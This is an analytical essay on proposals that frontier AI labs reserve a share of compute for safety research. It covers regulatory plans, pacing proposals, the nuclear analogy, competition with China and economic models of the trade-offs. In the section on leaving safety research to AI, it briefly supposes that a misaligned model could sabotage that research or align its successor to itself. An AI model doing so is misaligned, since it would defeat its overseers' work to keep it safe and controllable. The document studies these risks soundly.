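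Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for regulation, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would require large developers to test their models, hire independent evaluators and protect their systems from theft. It would also let the government block dangerous models. It would not require developers to spend a set share of their budgets on safety.

### More money, a fixed share or a slower pace

The argument can support three different demands: spend more on safety, spend a fixed share on it, or slow capability work until safety catches up. People often treat these as the same demand, although a company could meet one without meeting the others.

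The table shows three ways to reach a one-third share. It starts from Anthropic's estimate that safety work used 6 per cent of its research and development compute, and treats the other 94 per cent as capability work.

| Approach | Safety compute | Capability compute | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 6 | 94 | Nothing |
| Add safety work and leave capability work alone | 47 | 94 | Safety work grows nearly eightfold |
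| Move compute from capability to safety | 33 | 67 | Safety work grows more than fivefold and capability work falls by 29 per cent |
| Cut capability work and leave safety work alone | 6 | 12 | Capability work falls by 87 per cent |

A company can reach the target by cutting capability work, without doing any more safety research, or by adding safety work, without slowing down, provided it can get the chips. Adding safety work is better if the main problem is too little safety knowledge, while cutting capability work is better if capabilities are arriving too fast for anyone to keep up.

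Amodei's September essay belongs with the demand to slow down. He wrote that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough and that capability gains had to slow "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". His plan has three steps:

- Each frontier company would give outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes coordination difficult.
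- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei does not think a slowdown would have helped in 2023. Models at the time could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any serious degree, so he compared studying their alignment to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to improve alignment. His case for slowing down therefore depends on safety spending, because extra time would do little for a company that did no safety research.

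In his November essay, Amodei proposed a legal waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company could use a much more capable model to help build its successors. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that the 60-to-90-day period would delay AI able to automate nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months, and that the 14-day version would delay it by about four weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout. Lifland considers both estimates very uncertain.

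Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China, because he expects only many years of slower progress could make the risk very small. In a less specific open letter, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research.

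### Relabelling capability work as safety work

A company could meet a required share by relabeling more of its existing research as safety work. Ren and colleagues found that scores on one alignment test correlated closely with general capability, so a company could, for example, simply train a bigger model and present its higher score as progress on alignment.

AI Futures Project accepts that a regulator would find it very hard to separate safety research from capability research, because most research probably mixes the two and the company knows far more about it than the regulator does. It therefore proposes requiring companies to publish the code and results of everything that counts towards the 25 per cent, with limited exceptions. A company that used this compute for capability research would then pay the whole cost and share the findings with every competitor.

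The group would start with a floor of about 5 per cent, low enough to do little damage if companies spent all of it on capabilities. The floor would rise once the arrangement seemed to produce more safety research than capability gains. Companies could also meet the requirement by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits.

Publication reduces the incentive to cheat, but a company might keep its newest models and code out of the published experiments, and outsiders would then learn less about the systems that matter most. The group would therefore allow some secrecy, for example about a model's architecture, and let auditors approve further exceptions case by case.

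Even genuine safety research can improve capabilities. In its own projections, the group assumed that the 25 per cent spent on safety would speed up capabilities as much as spending another 5 per cent directly on capability research. That would double the capability effort the rule was meant to allow. Publishing those gains would also make them available to developers in other countries, including China.

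Requiring companies to publish their safety research would not guarantee its quality. A company could fill its quota with thousands of repetitive tests on old models, publish every result and learn almost nothing. Auditors could look for this, but judging the quality of research is harder than checking that it was published.

### Whether money is the main shortage

More money helps only if people can turn it into useful research. Chuzeville estimated that the AI safety field could make good use of about $920 million in the first year of a surge in donations. OpenAI alone planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, and a quarter of that would be $12.5 billion, more than thirteen times Chuzeville's estimate.

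Some of the missing knowledge may also depend on ideas nobody has had yet. Bengio and colleagues wrote that some problems may require "leaps of progress" and that they did not know whether technical work could solve them in time. Doubling the number of researchers makes a breakthrough more likely but does not guarantee one by a given date.

Limited time makes the shortage of people worse. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) suggests that superintelligence could arrive around early 2028 if nobody slows development. On that timetable, a student who started a doctorate in AI safety this autumn would finish too late to help. Even if superintelligence arrives several years later than that, spending on training people takes much longer to produce results than spending on chips.

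Still, some safety teams lack compute. Jan Leike complained that OpenAI's superalignment team, which already had well-known researchers, had struggled to get chips. Monitoring AI agents also uses a lot of compute without needing many more scientists, and a company could extend a monitoring system like OpenAI's to more of its agents fairly quickly.

Governments could also pay for results instead of effort. Bengio and colleagues suggested prizes and advance market commitments, in which a buyer promises to pay for something that does not exist yet. A government that offered a prize for a reliable way to detect deception, for example, would pay nothing if no one found one.

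The shortage of people is a good reason not to raise grants tenfold in a single year, but it is a weaker objection to reserving more of a company's own compute for safety, especially if the share rises in stages.

### Measuring spending or measuring risk

Safety's share of spending measures effort and may not reflect the choices that matter most. Suppose a company could train its models with a safer method that needs ten times as much compute. The training would still count as capability work, so safety's share of compute would fall even as the models became safer, and a rule based on that share would penalise the company.

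AI Futures Project recognises this problem and thinks the best kind of rule, in principle, is a limit on risk. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's work leads to catastrophe over a coming period, and the government would set a maximum for that chance. A company could stay under the limit by choosing safer methods, withdrawing a model that misbehaved or slowing down.

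The group also thinks that setting aside a fixed share of compute for safety would slow progress at the wrong time, because most of the delay would come while models were still fairly weak. It would prefer to gain time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI systems can help more with safety research.

Aviation already has a limit of this kind. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure condition per flight hour, and leaves the manufacturer to work out what meeting that limit will cost. Bengio and colleagues also recommended learning from aviation, where developers have to make the case that their systems are safe.

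AI is far from meeting aviation's safety standard. AI Futures Project suggested limiting each company to about a 1 per cent chance per month of causing an existential catastrophe. At that rate, three companies would reach a combined risk of about 40 per cent in 17 months. Each company's hourly risk would be roughly 14,000 times the limit for an aircraft, and the disaster would be far worse. The group called its limit "enormously high" but chose it because it doubted that the United States could do better alone while staying ahead of China.

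Engineers can estimate the failure rate of an aircraft part from tests and many hours of flight. Nobody has comparable data on AI takeovers, so assessors would have to rely heavily on judgement, and companies would press them for lower estimates. A government could also use a subjective risk score to punish a company it disliked. Requiring companies to use a set share of their compute for safety is cruder, but the rule applies equally to every company and is easier to check.

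By December, Lifland and his colleagues at AI Futures Project preferred caps on research compute to risk-based rules for now, though they still supported giving the government power to block dangerous models. Setting aside a temporary share of spending for safety could work alongside a later limit on risk by funding some of the research that assessors need.

### The nuclear comparison and the 25 per cent proposal

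In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a forum post from November 2026, the pseudonymous writer ptd (2026) called on companies to give a quarter of their compute to safety once models reach a set level of capability. The share, which ptd took directly from another industry, would rise further as models improved.

The figure of 25 per cent is the midpoint of ptd's estimate that safety often takes 20 to 30 per cent of a nuclear plant's capital cost. The threshold is a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one number. ptd reached it by comparing disasters:

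- The most damaging AI attack so far, in ptd's view, was a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which cost about $3 billion to $6 billion. The strongest public model at the time scored 169.
- The Chernobyl nuclear disaster cost about $700 billion.
- Each additional 5 points on the index doubles the danger.

An increase from 169 to 205 is 7.2 doublings, which multiplies the danger by about 147. An attack like the Binance hack would then cause roughly $440 billion to $880 billion in damage, a range that includes the Chernobyl figure.

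ptd admits that the doubling rule is heavily simplified. It comes from an observed link between the index and the length of tasks that models can complete, and a model that can work for twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous. If the danger doubled every 10 points instead, the damage at 205 would be only about $36 billion to $73 billion.

The nuclear figure is also uncertain. One of the two sources ptd cites summarises answers from reactor vendors for a European programme on small reactors. Vendors have to decide which costs count as safety, and much of the equipment serves two purposes. A cooling system, for example, lets a plant produce power and keeps the reactor from overheating. Instruction training for AI models is hard to classify for the same reason.

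The American Action Forum, a think tank critical of regulation, used industry data to calculate that regulation accounted for 18.8 per cent of capital spending at US nuclear plants in 2008 and 24 per cent in 2010. These figures are similar to ptd's estimate, but the similarity does little to confirm either, because the Forum's figures cover annual spending at existing plants to comply with rules, while ptd's estimate concerns the full capital cost of a plant.

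The cost of compliance also rose, from $9.6 million per plant in 2006 to $32.7 million in 2015. When the American Action Forum included fees and paperwork, it estimated the average burden at about $60 million per plant each year.

Higher spending does not show that nuclear plants became safer by the same amount. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, noted that it is hard to separate the cost of regulation from the cost of bad management and design decisions, and that nobody knows whether the stricter American rules were worth the cost. Some of those rules followed accidents, such as a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. In the worst cases, builders had to redo work mid-construction because the standards had changed.

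Nuclear power shows that a dangerous industry can spend a large part of its budget on safety and compliance and still operate, but it does not support 25 per cent as the right figure for AI. A nuclear plant's safety costs come largely from the equipment and work that specific standards require. Much of that spending goes on proven protections at a particular site, comparable to filters and monitoring in AI. The call for a one-third share is mostly about research into unsolved problems.

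ptd does not think 25 per cent would be enough either, and calls it a bad joke next to plans that would limit capability research to less than a fifth of compute. The proposal's main attraction is that it sets a condition in advance. Companies may find it easier to promise a share for a future level of capability than to give up chips today, although the promise is only useful if someone can check it when the time comes.

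### Falling behind rivals

A company that moves compute from capability work to safety may lose ground to one that does not. Semafor reported that Anthropic dropped a safety pledge partly for this reason. The company had promised to stop training a model that passed a danger threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe, but an executive saw little sense in making promises alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

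By a rough calculation, reserving a fixed share of research compute for safety might delay a company's capability work by a few months. If a company raised safety from 6 per cent of its research compute to one-third without adding chips, its capability compute would fall from 94 per cent of the total to 67. If its total compute tripled every year, its capability compute would return to its earlier level in just under four months. With a 25 per cent share for safety, this would take about two and a half months. Better algorithms could shorten the delay, and losing experiments that speed up later research could lengthen it.

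A one-third share for safety could delay American developers by about four months, which is serious in a close race. The British and American institutes found DeepSeek V4 Pro to be four to eight months behind the leading American models. If Chinese developers kept their pace, the delay could use up half of an eight-month lead and nearly all of a four-month one.

American companies might lose their lead over China if they had to spend more on safety. AI Futures Project argues that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less advanced models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. This would preserve some of the lead, but nobody knows how much. A law that applied to every large American developer would at least prevent a company that spent more on safety from losing to its domestic rivals.

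President Trump has rejected a slowdown. Mills quotes his post that "Whoever wins AI, WINS!", and according to Grech (2026) in the newsletter article *Dario Is Right*, Trump said that pacing would give China a competitive advantage. This objection is much stronger against a long pause by one country than against a rule that delays development by a few months. In *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, josefely (2026) argues that a one-sided slowdown fails and that the two countries would need ways to check on each other.

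Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, accepts that AI is dangerous but opposes the idea that safety-minded companies must stop on their own. If no global pause is possible, he wants those companies to stay ahead and coordinate a pause among themselves that lasts as long as their joint lead. They would use those months for alignment research and release their systems just before less careful rivals caught up.

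Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this plan is in practice the same as open racing, because in both cases a company speeds up believing it is on the good side. The criticism also applies to spending, since a company can always say that it will do the safety research later, once its lead is secure, and its rivals can give it a reason to wait at every stage. A safety share of spending that applies from the start makes a promise to do the research easier to check.

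Who designs the rule also matters. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's company was winning the race when he called for it to slow down, and argued that the industry should not police itself. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both welcomed Amodei's proposal, so it appealed to companies other than the leader. But a limit that applies to every company can still protect whichever one is ahead when it takes effect. This is a stronger reason for governments to write the rule than for having no rule.

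### Putting growth first

JD Vance argued in Paris in February 2025 that building AI mattered more than "hand-wringing about safety". His argument was partly about competition, but there is also a humanitarian case for speed, which Amodei makes well even though he wants to slow down. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If he is right about the cures, even a few months' delay would mean many more deaths.

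Setting aside a share for safety need not delay most of these benefits. Under AI Futures Project's rule, at least 70 per cent of compute would go to customers, who include hospitals, scientists and ordinary businesses. These customers could have more access to existing models even while the next generation arrived later. The delay would affect benefits that only a more capable model can provide, which may include some of Amodei's cures.

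The disagreement depends partly on forecasts. Buterin divides people into those who expect AI to be a revolution on the scale of industrialisation or the internet, and those who think AI powerful enough to destroy the world may be less than three years away. Even if both groups value growth equally, the first can reasonably see a large safety budget as a tax on progress, while the second will see it as cheap insurance.

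They may also disagree about values, such as whether to accept a small risk of a permanent disaster to help patients who are ill now. A poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, which josefely cites, found in early October 2026 that 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent thought the speed was about right and 8 per cent thought it was too slow. The poll suggests that the public does not share Vance's priority, but people who want slower development may be more worried about jobs or electricity than about catastrophe, and the question was not about safety budgets.

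### Leaving safety research to AI

If AI systems can soon do safety research much more cheaply than people can, spending a third of the budget on that research now may be wasteful. Alexander's plan relies on this, as companies would leave their most important alignment research until the last moment so that they could use systems close to superintelligence. Amodei's comparison with bacteria supports part of the argument, since researchers can learn much more from today's models than from those of 2023.

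Researchers who use AI systems to help make AI trustworthy would have to trust those systems before solving that problem. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2023 that people must learn to make AI safe before they can rely on powerful AI for defence. The AI Futures Project worries that a misaligned model could sabotage the research or align the next model to itself. Some safety work therefore has to come first, including developing ways to catch a model that does either.

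The late period may also be very short. Lifland doubts that people are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI doing much of the research. A company without safety staff, tests or monitoring would have to build them up in the last few months, while its rivals were catching up.

Cheap AI agents would still need chips to do safety research. If such agents could study alignment, the number a company ran would depend on how much compute it gave them, and each chip would produce more safety research than it does today. Automation is therefore a reason to spend less on some human research now and to reserve more compute for later. ptd's proposal to raise safety's share as capability rises fits this better than a constant one-third share does.

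## Economic models of how to divide computing power

Economists can turn the argument into equations and change one assumption at a time to see whether giving safety a larger share of computing power is still worthwhile. This shows which assumptions decide the answer and which hardly matter, though economists cannot work out the right share from theory alone.

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built an economic model of how to divide computing power in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. Its main question is whether the chips for extra safety research should come from customers or capability researchers.

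### Three uses for the same chips

The model has one AI company, whose stock of chips doubles every six months. The company divides its compute among capability research (a share called x), safety research (s) and customers (i), so x + s + i = 1. In the reference case, which Gan calls full speed, the shares are 50, 5 and 45 per cent. Safety therefore gets about 9 per cent of research compute, somewhat more than the 6 per cent measured at Anthropic.

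The company starts with AI that can fully automate coding and works towards AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Capability, F, rises from 0 at the first point to 1 at the second, which takes 18 months at full speed. The pace depends on how good the current model is at research and on the square root of the compute used for capability research. Because of the square root, halving the share of compute that goes to capability research slows progress by only 29 per cent at first. The growing stock of chips then makes up some of the lost time, and the company reaches F = 1 about four months late.

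The danger is a permanent loss of human control over AI. The hazard, λ, is the chance per month that this happens if it has not happened already:

λ = (h + k × pace of progress) × e^(−S)

Here h is the danger from having a model of a given capability for a month, and k is the danger from each further gain in capability. S is safety knowledge, which builds up over time and reduces both dangers by the same proportion. Each rise of 0.69 in S halves them. On Gan's numbers, a company that devotes 5 per cent of its compute to safety raises S by that much in about eight months.

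The cumulative hazard, H, is the hazard added up over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed, H is 1.39, so the probability is 75 per cent.

Safety compute has diminishing returns. In the reference case, half of the company's learning comes from studying models already in use, which needs no dedicated compute. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute. Doubling that share from 5 to 10 per cent therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

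A regulator chooses the split that makes the probability of catastrophe as low as possible within two limits:

- Customers may lose only a set amount of service. In the main case this is 11.5 per cent of what they would have received during the 18 months.
- No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late. This limit stands for a foreign rival, since the AI Futures Project estimated that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped.

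The value customers get from compute also rises with its square root, so cutting their compute by 22 per cent reduces that value by only 11.5 per cent.

### Who should give up the compute

Taking compute for safety research from customers does not delay new capabilities, but taking it from capability research does. The delay gives safety researchers longer to learn before each dangerous step, though the company also spends longer with each risky model. In the main case the extra learning matters more, and a point of compute taken from capability research removes 25 per cent more hazard than a point taken from customers.

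Slowing research also hurts customers, because they get better models later and because the company takes longer to finish its capability research and free those chips for other uses. Each percentage point of compute taken from research delays the finish by 0.11 months, or about three days. How much customers lose from that delay depends on how much of the freed compute they could have used.

The table shows the effect of moving one more percentage point of compute to safety when the split is 50 per cent for research, 14.8 per cent for safety and 35.2 per cent for customers. Service is measured in units specific to the model.

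| Source of the extra point | Cumulative hazard removed | Service lost | Hazard removed per unit of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 0.39 | 0.084 |
| Research, if customers can use all the freed compute | 0.041 | 0.66 | 0.062 |
| Research, if they can use none of it | 0.041 | 0.37 | 0.111 |

Taking compute from research removes 25 per cent more hazard than taking it from customers, so it is the better choice as long as customers lose less than 25 per cent more service, or about 0.49 units. That loss rises with the share of compute that customers can use after the finish, and it reaches 0.49 units when the share is 63.5 per cent. Above this threshold, the compute for extra safety should come from customers, and below it some should come from capability research as well.

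### From 75 per cent to 51

If customers pay and the shares stay constant, safety's share can rise to 14.8 per cent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 per cent. Gan found a better rule, in which safety's share starts at more than a third of all compute and falls in steps to 5 per cent by the halfway point in capability. This rule lowers the probability of catastrophe to 51 per cent without delaying any capability.

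The same rule lowers a starting risk of 25 per cent to 14 per cent. In both cases it removes about 49 per cent of the cumulative hazard. That proportion is more informative than either final probability, which depends mostly on Gan's starting risk.

"Early" refers to capability rather than time. Under the model's formula, progress speeds up so much that the company reaches the halfway point in capability only around month 15 of 18, so safety keeps its extra compute for most of the period. Gan also assumes that three-quarters of the full-speed hazard comes in the second half of capability development, roughly the last three months.

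In this model, early safety work produces knowledge that protects against everything that comes later, and customers lose less because the company's models are still weak and it has few chips.

This result seems to conflict with the case for leaving safety research to better AI systems, but it depends on the main case's assumption that capability research becomes ten times as productive as models improve, while safety research becomes no more productive. Compute for safety research would rise relative to compute for customers only if the productivity of safety research grew by a factor of more than 3.16 over the period, and even that might not be enough. Gan tested a threefold rise, just below that minimum. If AI helped safety research as much as it helps capability research in the model, saving compute for later could be the better plan.

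### What a calculated best share means

The 14.8 per cent is the largest constant share that customers can fund if they give up 11.5 per cent of their services. A regulator who accepted a larger loss would get a larger share, as the table shows. Capability research keeps 50 per cent of compute in every row.

| Services customers lose | Safety's share of all compute | Safety's share of research compute | Probability of catastrophe |
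|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 9% | 75% |
| 11.5% | 15% | 23% | 58% |
| 34.5% | 31% | 38% | 41% |
| 69.1% | 46% | 48% | 31% |

The model can therefore show how much service customers would lose if safety research received a given share of compute, but people still have to decide how much loss to accept. For example, meeting the call for safety to receive one-third of research spending would take 25 per cent of all compute if capability research kept its 50 per cent. Customers would lose about a quarter of their services, more than twice the limit in Gan's main case.

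When that much compute is given up, it also matters more where it comes from. As customers lose compute, each further percentage point harms them more. Once they have given up about 30 per cent of their services, taking compute from capability research does less harm than taking more from customers, even if customers could use all the compute that the research would later free.

### If research already takes most of the compute

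If capability research starts with 65 per cent of compute instead of 50, one percentage point is a smaller part of the research effort, so taking it away delays the finish by 0.09 months instead of 0.11. The shorter delay raises the threshold from 63.5 to 97.4 per cent. Customers can never get more than 95 per cent, because safety research keeps 5, so the compute for extra safety research should come from capability research, however much customers can use.

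The answer changes when research's share passes 64 per cent, and real companies have been both above and below that threshold. Gan cites estimates that research and development took about three-quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. Anthropic's stock market filing implies that at least 73 per cent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went on something other than serving paying customers.

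Gan concludes from the Anthropic figure that extra safety compute should come from slowing capability research. This is reasonable but not certain, since the 73 per cent includes free users and the company's internal use of its models. Capability research alone could be below 64 per cent.

### Choosing a share in advance

A government would have to set the share of computing power for safety research before it knew how well that research works. Gan tested this with 13 versions of the technology, including some in which safety research was weak or its lessons carried over poorly to stronger models. In the ten versions where safety work did not advance capability, a constant share chosen in advance came within 0.28 percentage points of the best constant share for that version.

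Not knowing whether safety research will succeed does the regulator little harm, because a given split of computing power causes the same delay and the same loss of service either way. The regulator therefore knows in advance which splits keep both within acceptable limits. The ranking of those splits barely changes when safety research becomes more or less productive.

In the other three versions, computing power used for safety advanced capability a fifth as much as capability research did. The AI Futures Project assumed the same ratio for its 25 per cent safety rule. With this effect, new capabilities arrive sooner and customers lose less service. A regulator who knew about the effect could require more safety research, but one who did not would have to choose a share that was acceptable in every version. In the main case, that caution could raise risk by up to 5.9 percentage points.

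These comparisons are all between constant shares. A constant share still leaves the probability of catastrophe almost 7 percentage points higher than the rule that starts high and falls. Even with a well-chosen share, the probability stays at 99 per cent if the danger continues at full strength after the 18 months.

### Safety and growth in earlier models

Two earlier models dealt with a whole society instead of one company. In *Life and Growth*, Jones (2016) studied how people should divide their effort between technologies that save lives and technologies that raise consumption. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their wellbeing, while staying alive becomes more valuable to them. Under standard assumptions, they then choose more safety, even though growth is slower than it could have been.

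Some data fit this prediction. Health-related work rose from about 7 per cent of American research and development in 1960 to more than 25 per cent in 2006, according to the NBER Reporter (2013). An ageing population could explain part of this increase, so the trend is weak evidence about how societies treat rare catastrophes.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that growth in that model is less valuable than safety and competes with it for inventors, but is not harmful in itself. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner, 2019) treats growth itself as a source of danger. In its model, the yearly risk of catastrophe is proportional to C^ε ÷ H^β, where C is total consumption and H is total spending on safety (not the cumulative hazard in Gan's model). ε and β measure how strongly C and H affect the risk.

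Under this formula, if a constant fraction of workers and scientists works on safety, C and H eventually grow at the same rate, and whether that fraction is enough depends on which exponent is larger. If ε is larger by 0.2, the risk rises by 15 per cent each time C and H double, and catastrophe is certain in the end. The risk instead falls by 13 per cent with each doubling if β is larger by 0.2, and humanity may survive indefinitely.

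Aschenbrenner then let people adjust the share. If the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough, they move workers and scientists into safety as they get richer, and the risk can rise and then fall. Faster growth makes the dangerous period worse but shorter, which can improve the chance of long-run survival. If ε is much larger than β and research gets harder quickly, no choice of share prevents an eventual catastrophe.

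In a later paper with the same title, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) also found that some growth usually lowers total risk. An economy that stops growing is still at risk if dangerous technology already exists, and growth brings both safety inventions and the wealth to pay for them.

Safety's share rises over time in the models by Jones and Aschenbrenner, but in Gan's model, computing power for safety falls relative to computing power for customers. The older models cover generations, while Gan's covers 18 months. Gan also gives a unit of service the same weight at every date, whereas people in the older models care less about extra consumption as they get richer. In Gan's main case, the danger ends when the company finishes, but in the older models it lasts as long as civilisation does.

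Aschenbrenner's and Gan's models each have a single decision-maker who wants to balance the risks sensibly. Carl Shulman, quoted in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, objected that Aschenbrenner treats risk policy as one collective choice for the whole world. This objection is serious for AI, because companies compete and others bear much of the risk. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) modelled a race between firms and found that the danger also depends on market structure and institutions.

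### How much of national income to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) turned from growth in general to AI. In his model, the best ratio of safety spending to consumption is the product of how much the risk falls when spending rises, the size of the risk, and the value of life. US agencies value an average American's life at about $10 million, or roughly 180 times a year's consumption. With deliberately low guesses, the ratio is 0.01 × 1 per cent × 180, or 1.8 per cent.

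The full calculation gives a much larger answer, 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for a decade, even with no value placed on future generations. It assumes a 1 per cent risk of extinction, half of it preventable. It also assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove half of that preventable risk.

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different values. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, but it was zero in the third of runs that combined a low risk with spending that did little to reduce it. People who agree on the value of life can therefore reach opposite conclusions if they disagree about whether safety research works.

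Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculated the most that society should be willing to pay to remove existential risk from AI completely. They put it at 10 per cent of consumption a year or more, even if the risk is about 1 per cent. Nobody knows how to remove the risk completely.

These sums are also far more than safety researchers could use soon. One per cent of US GDP is about $290 billion, roughly 300 times what Chuzeville thought the field could spend well in the first year of a surge. Jones's formula does not limit how fast the field can hire and train people.

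### Inputs that nobody has measured

Gan describes the results as what follows from one scenario, not as estimates of real risk. Most of the important inputs are assumptions:

| Input | Value | Basis | Data that could test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk at full speed | 75% or 25% | An AI Futures Project example and a forecasting group's estimate | None yet |
| Benefit of a 12-month pause at the start | Cuts 75% to 40% | Gan's reading of the same example | How much particular safety work lowers assessed risk |
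| Split of compute | 50/5/45 | Assumed | Audited company reports |
| Effect of research compute on progress | Square root | Assumed | Capability scores alongside research compute |
| Value of compute to customers | Square root | Assumed | Long-run demand as prices fall |
| Growth of compute | Doubles every six months | Close to Anthropic's recent spending, a fast case | Installed and idle chips |

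The headline result depends most on the assumed benefit of a pause, because Gan used that benefit to set how productive safety research is. The AI Futures Project gave 40 per cent, "for the sake of example", as the risk under a whole system of safety rules. Those rules would also lower the risk in ways other than safety research, and if these account for part of the improvement, safety research is less productive than the model assumes. If a pause cuts the risk only to 50 per cent, the best customer-funded rule leaves it at 58 per cent instead of 51, and if a pause cuts it to 30 per cent, the rule leaves it at 43.

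The value of compute to customers largely determines whether compute for safety research should come from customer services or from capability research. One study that Gan cites found that when the price of using language models falls by 1 per cent, use rises by just over 1 per cent in the short run. In this model, that would mean each extra unit of service is worth much less than the one before, and the compute should always come from capability research. Demand may respond more to price over several years, as businesses find new uses, which would favour taking the compute from customers.

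The model also leaves out how a rival would respond, apart from the 12-month limit. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) studies competing companies but uses the same 50 and 5 per cent shares and the same 18 months, so agreement between the two papers would not independently support those inputs.

Companies could supply much of the missing data. Gan lists four things to measure: research compute, customer use and idle capacity, progress in capability, and how much particular safety work reduces assessed risk. Auditors could collect the compute figures through disclosures like those Dean and Larsen propose, and evaluators already track capability. The effect of safety work on risk is much harder to measure.
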